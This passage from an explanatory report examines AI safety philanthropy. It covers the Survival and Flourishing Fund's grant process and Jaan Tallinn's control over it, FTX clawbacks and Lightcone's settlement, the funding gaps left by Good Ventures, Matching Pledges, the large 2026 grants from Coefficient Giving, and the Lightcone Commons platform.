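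The full round is slow, with five months between the deadline and the decisions in 2026. SFF addresses this mainly through Speculation Grants, and Speculators approved more than $8 million of them in April and May that year. Chen, too, praised their speed. But SFF stopped Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations during the round. Habryka said this affected about 25 groups and guessed that it had delayed between $3 million and $10 million. Many of the groups had been relying on early grants because the main round was so slow.

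### How much Tallinn decides

Recommenders choose the order in which they would fund applicants, and Tallinn controls most of the rest. He helps choose the Recommenders, and either he or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators. He sets the total budget and each Recommender's share of it. He can also adjust the final amounts, decline recommended grants, or make grants that the process did not recommend.

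Habryka sees an advantage in the Funder moving last. A Recommender might give a favorite applicant a low value, hoping someone else will pay for it, and a Funder who reads the reasoning can spot this and withdraw money. Recommenders also have a reason to criticize each other's judgments, whereas a foundation's staff may prefer to appear united in front of its donor.

The drawback is that Recommenders compete for Tallinn's approval, which gives them a reason to recommend what he will like. They also have no authority once the round ends. A foundation's grant officer can follow a group for years, offer money in return for a change of plan, or indicate what support to expect next year. A Recommender can do little of this, because neither the Recommender nor the applicant knows who will judge the next round or how much money Tallinn will let them direct.

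## What relying on a few donors meant for grantees

Some of the Future Fund's grantees never received the money it had promised, and others had to return money they had already spent. Under US bankruptcy law, the estate of a failed company can reclaim payments the company made before it failed and share the money among creditors. A charity may have to repay a grant even if it spent the money honestly on its work.

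Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, asked a court to let it repay all $22.5 million it had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka guessed in *Habryka's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. Someone replied only that the money was already secured and that the charity's projects would not have to contribute. BERI, which had handled Tallinn's grants before SFF, also returned all its FTX money.

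For two years, grantees that kept their FTX money risked having to repay it. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Grantees that the estate had not sued by then were probably safe, unless they had signed an agreement extending the deadline.

### Lightcone's debts

Lightcone Infrastructure received about $4 million in grants from FTX. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said it had spent or committed nearly all of this before FTX failed, and had run out of money by early 2023. He asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF's grant that year barely covered Lightcone's existing bills. Lightcone offered a large part of its remaining assets to FTX's estate, which refused and later sued.

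Some forum readers had little sympathy for Lightcone. One asked why it had not returned the money voluntarily. Another pointed out that it had at least got some charitable work out of the grants, while FTX's victims had got nothing.

The two sides eventually settled. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, says Lightcone returned about half of its FTX money and spent another 15% on legal fees. Tallinn and SFC, which runs SFF, provided $1.7 million for the settlement, most of it as an advance on future grants. Until Tallinn has recovered $1.29 million, he expects to pay half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone.

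Lightcone was also losing its other large funder. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years. Most of this was for LessWrong and new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. Good Ventures later stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone, which left SFF as its only large funder. About half of SFF's Recommenders had typically been barred from funding Lightcone, largely because they were friends with its staff.

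Lightcone estimated very roughly that it could count on only a sixth of its 2022 funding. Its annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million. It survived partly because Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each in 2023. By late 2025 it relied mostly on individual donors, and Habryka expected to close Lightcone if that winter's fundraiser raised less than $1.4 million.

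A charity asking for donations has good reason to stress how much it needs them. Lightcone said none of its past funders thought less of its work than before, but the exit grant suggests that in 2023 Open Philanthropy already wanted to stop supporting part of it. Accounts like this one also come mostly from groups that survived, because groups that have closed no longer write fundraising appeals.

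### The shortage of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, wrote that grantmakers used to tell him they lacked good projects and now told him they lacked money. He was relying mostly on word of mouth, but that September an LTFF manager also said the fund would be short by $450,000 a month for the next six months, or $2.7 million in all. This was partly because Open Philanthropy was replacing its direct support for the fund with a temporary offer to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million.

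At Open Philanthropy, by contrast, a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical AI safety grants too much, according to Peter Favaloro, who worked on them. When his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. A good applicant could therefore fail to get a grant from the LTFF for lack of money and from Open Philanthropy for lack of staff time. The number of rejected applications doesn't distinguish between these reasons or indicate how many of the projects were good.

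In June 2024 the shortage became worse for certain kinds of work when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several "sub-causes". These made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one area. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the work, but that it had taken on more causes than its leaders had time to engage with. It hoped other donors would step in.

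Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the work Good Ventures would not fund included research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Lightcone Infrastructure reported another limit, on projects that played almost any role in building the "rationality community", the people around LessWrong who try to improve their reasoning. Moskovitz wrote that he thought all the areas were valuable in expectation, but that every cause took some of his energy, including those he felt less sure about.

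Good Ventures later became open again to funding work on digital minds, and agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy projects case by case. Until then, groups in these areas had to find other money.

### Whether SFF filled the gaps

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was a Recommender in SFF's 2024 round. In December 2024 he published a list of organisations that he thought needed more money. He attributed the funding gaps mainly to Good Ventures, which he estimated supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. He listed areas that Good Ventures had stopped funding, as well as groups it could not easily support. For example, some think tanks outside the US did not want to seem under American influence, and foundations cannot legally fund political campaigns.

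Todd guessed that groups Good Ventures didn't fund had access to only about a quarter of the available money. He estimated that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round. By that estimate, SFF was turning down work that was considerably better value than some of what Good Ventures would have funded.

SFF did support most of the groups he named in its next round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended these amounts in 2025, some of them partly as Matching Pledges:

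| Organisation | Recommended | Matching Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $500,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | $200,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | none |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | none |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $565,000 | $38,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| Simon Institute | $400,000 | none |
| MATS Research | $289,000 | none |
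| Center for AI Safety | $289,000 | none |

SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, received $250,000 in 2024, and Todd would have been happy to see it get $1 million. Combined funding for the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund fell from $2.7 million to about $1.1 million. Non-trivial, a programme for high-school students with a $1 million funding gap, is not among the published recommendations.

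SFF also recommended $244,000 for a network working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason. Todd had said that Open Philanthropy thought most such work fell below its bar for funding, so some groups had another possible source of funding in SFF. But SFF had supported Lightcone and theoretical research for years, so these grants don't show that it changed course to fill gaps left by Good Ventures.

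### The risks of having few donors

Berger himself called relying so heavily on one funder "a structural risk". Todd noted that one donor often supplied 80% of an organisation's money. A group that dependent can close if its main donor turns it down, even for reasons that have little to do with its work. Lightcone nearly closed this way and survived only at a much smaller size.

A dominant funder can also discourage people without refusing them anything. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from working on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, although he had meant Lightspeed to attract donors besides Tallinn. Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for a system that distributed his own money. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy's refusal was "not a crazy decision", but objected more to the discouragement. Moskovitz replied that he regretted the lost time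 and accepted much of the responsibility. He had not intended his decisions to have a "chilling effect" on Open Philanthropy's staff, but he trusted Habryka's report that they had.

Applicants may also imitate what the few evaluators seem to like. One reader of *Introducing Lightcone Commons* asked whether applicants should study the projects that effective altruists usually fund, or whether that would count as gaming the system. The inflated requests in earlier SFF rounds show that applicants respond to how a funder works. It is harder to tell how many have changed their research to suit a donor, because few would admit this in public while they needed the money.

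The donors' fortunes can also fall together. In 2022, FTX failed during a slump in cryptocurrency prices, and Open Philanthropy's capital shrank partly because Meta's share price fell. Tallinn tied his 2020–2024 pledge to the price of ether, which suggests that he held much of his wealth in cryptocurrency too. But his grants rose slightly in 2022, so a fall in prices does not necessarily reduce giving immediately.

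AI companies have since become another shared source of wealth. In 2021, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, and Moskovitz took part. If both still hold shares, a fall in the company's value would affect SFF and Coefficient Giving at the same time. Smaller donors can also hold shares in AI companies. One reader of Todd's list said it had convinced them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares to donate more quickly.

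Stan argued that independent scrutiny of advanced AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This helps safety groups in one way, because their donors grow richer as AI advances, when there is probably more safety work to do. But groups that investigate AI companies would depend on people who profit from those companies, and could lose funding in a crash even if the technology remained dangerous.

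### What a few expert funders can do well

More donors would not necessarily make better decisions, because few people have experience judging this work. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do AI safety grantmaking. He expected them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon, or about $17–33 million per grantmaker. If ten new foundations hired from this group, they might mostly take evaluators from existing funders and from each other.

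Even two funders can catch some of each other's mistakes if they judge differently. Lightcone, for example, could still get money from SFF after Good Ventures refused to fund it. Todd suggested that smaller donors act as "angel donors", who find new organisations and give them their first funding. Open Philanthropy could take over once a group had shown results. He thought Open Philanthropy was most likely to miss individuals, urgent requests and new groups needing less than $250,000, all of which SFF's Speculation Grants and the LTFF are better suited to.

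A second funder helps less when both funders draw on the same circle of people. If friendship bars half of SFF's Recommenders from funding Lightcone, many of the other applicants probably know their evaluators too. The second funder also has to last. Moskovitz wrote that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on the problem again after FTX was gone. Another commenter thought FTX and Open Philanthropy had never been enough.

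### Matching Pledges

SFF introduced Matching Pledges in 2025 to bring in more donors and make its grantees less dependent on SFF. Tallinn called them an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, and said applicants could ignore the option.

SFF sets a rate for each pledge, such as $0.50, $1 or $3 for every dollar the group raises from outside. To collect a pledge of $90,000, a group would have to raise $180,000 at the lowest of these rates but only $30,000 at the highest. The S-Process counts the outside money as part of the grant's benefit, so applicants who accept a pledge get a better evaluation. Pledges made up $9.7 million (28%) of the $34.3 million SFF recommended in 2025.

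Most of the money that depended on other donors, $8.83 million, was for 29 recipients in the round itself, and five of them accounted for more than half. For some groups, nearly the whole award was conditional in this way. PIBBSS, which trains and supports AI safety researchers, was due $1.014 million, of which $994,000 depended on other donors. If those donors didn't give, a group could have a large recommendation from SFF and still be unable to pay its staff.

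In Lightcone's late 2025 appeal, SFF pledged to match up to $2.6 million in donations at 12.5%, so a $1,000 donation would bring in another $125, and the whole match was worth at most $325,000. The rate would have been 25% if Lightcone had not owed Tallinn half of its SFF money. Lightcone had already raised about $3.1 million over the previous year, so it clearly could attract donors without a match this large.

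It is therefore hard to say whether the pledges drew in new donors. SFF pays out a pledge only if the recipient has raised outside money, but that money could have come from a regular supporter or from someone who would otherwise have given it to another AI safety group. A better test would compare first-time donors and total giving across similar groups with and without pledges.

### New money in 2026

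Coefficient Giving began making much larger grants in 2026. In July it committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Berger calling the commitment Coefficient Giving's biggest technical AI safety grant yet. SFF's 2025 round totaled less than a quarter of that amount.

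Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, a marked change from the years when Open Philanthropy had too few staff to consider many smaller projects. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, so the grant has created another organisation that depends on a single donor. Resolution plans to seek other funders after it has shown results.

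Berger expected wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, Stan reported in September. The forecast depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and it covered every cause, not just AI safety. A donor whose wealth is mostly in one of these companies' shares could also struggle to promise a charity a fixed sum for several years, because the share price may change sharply.

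Mowshowitz worried that the new donors would be too busy to choose grants themselves. He expected many to pick safe, well-known charities or hand their money to cautious intermediaries that all make the same mistakes, while others might give little away for years.

Lightcone Commons is meant to help with the reliance on a few donors. Habryka and his team built it on their earlier work on the S-Process, but it serves many donors at once. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka expected $15–25 million in the first round and similar amounts every three months. Donors can follow one or more evaluators, bring their own, or choose grants directly, and they can withdraw until the round closes.

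The platform also tries to stop donors from waiting for each other. *The commons without the tragedy*, by Lightcone Commons, explains that every donor would like to go last, because if someone else pays for a project, they have more left for other things. Donors who want the same project therefore share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has three times the budget of another and would fund a project up to a total of $100,000, while the smaller donor would fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 into $75,000 and $25,000, and the smaller donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

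Habryka dropped the automatic advantage for Matching Pledges. Applicants can still ask for a pledge, but evaluators judge whether it makes the grant more worthwhile. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, which could attract more people to the work. This payment also gives them a financial reason to recommend what the largest donors like.

The first round had more donors than SFF usually does, including the LTFF and another AI fund, with about $2 million each, and several smaller or anonymous donors. But Habryka named Tallinn and Moskovitz as two of the biggest. One reader wondered how Lightcone could coordinate other people's giving when it so often seemed close to bankruptcy. By November the platform had decided its first grants, and applicants who missed that round could expect an answer in January 2027.
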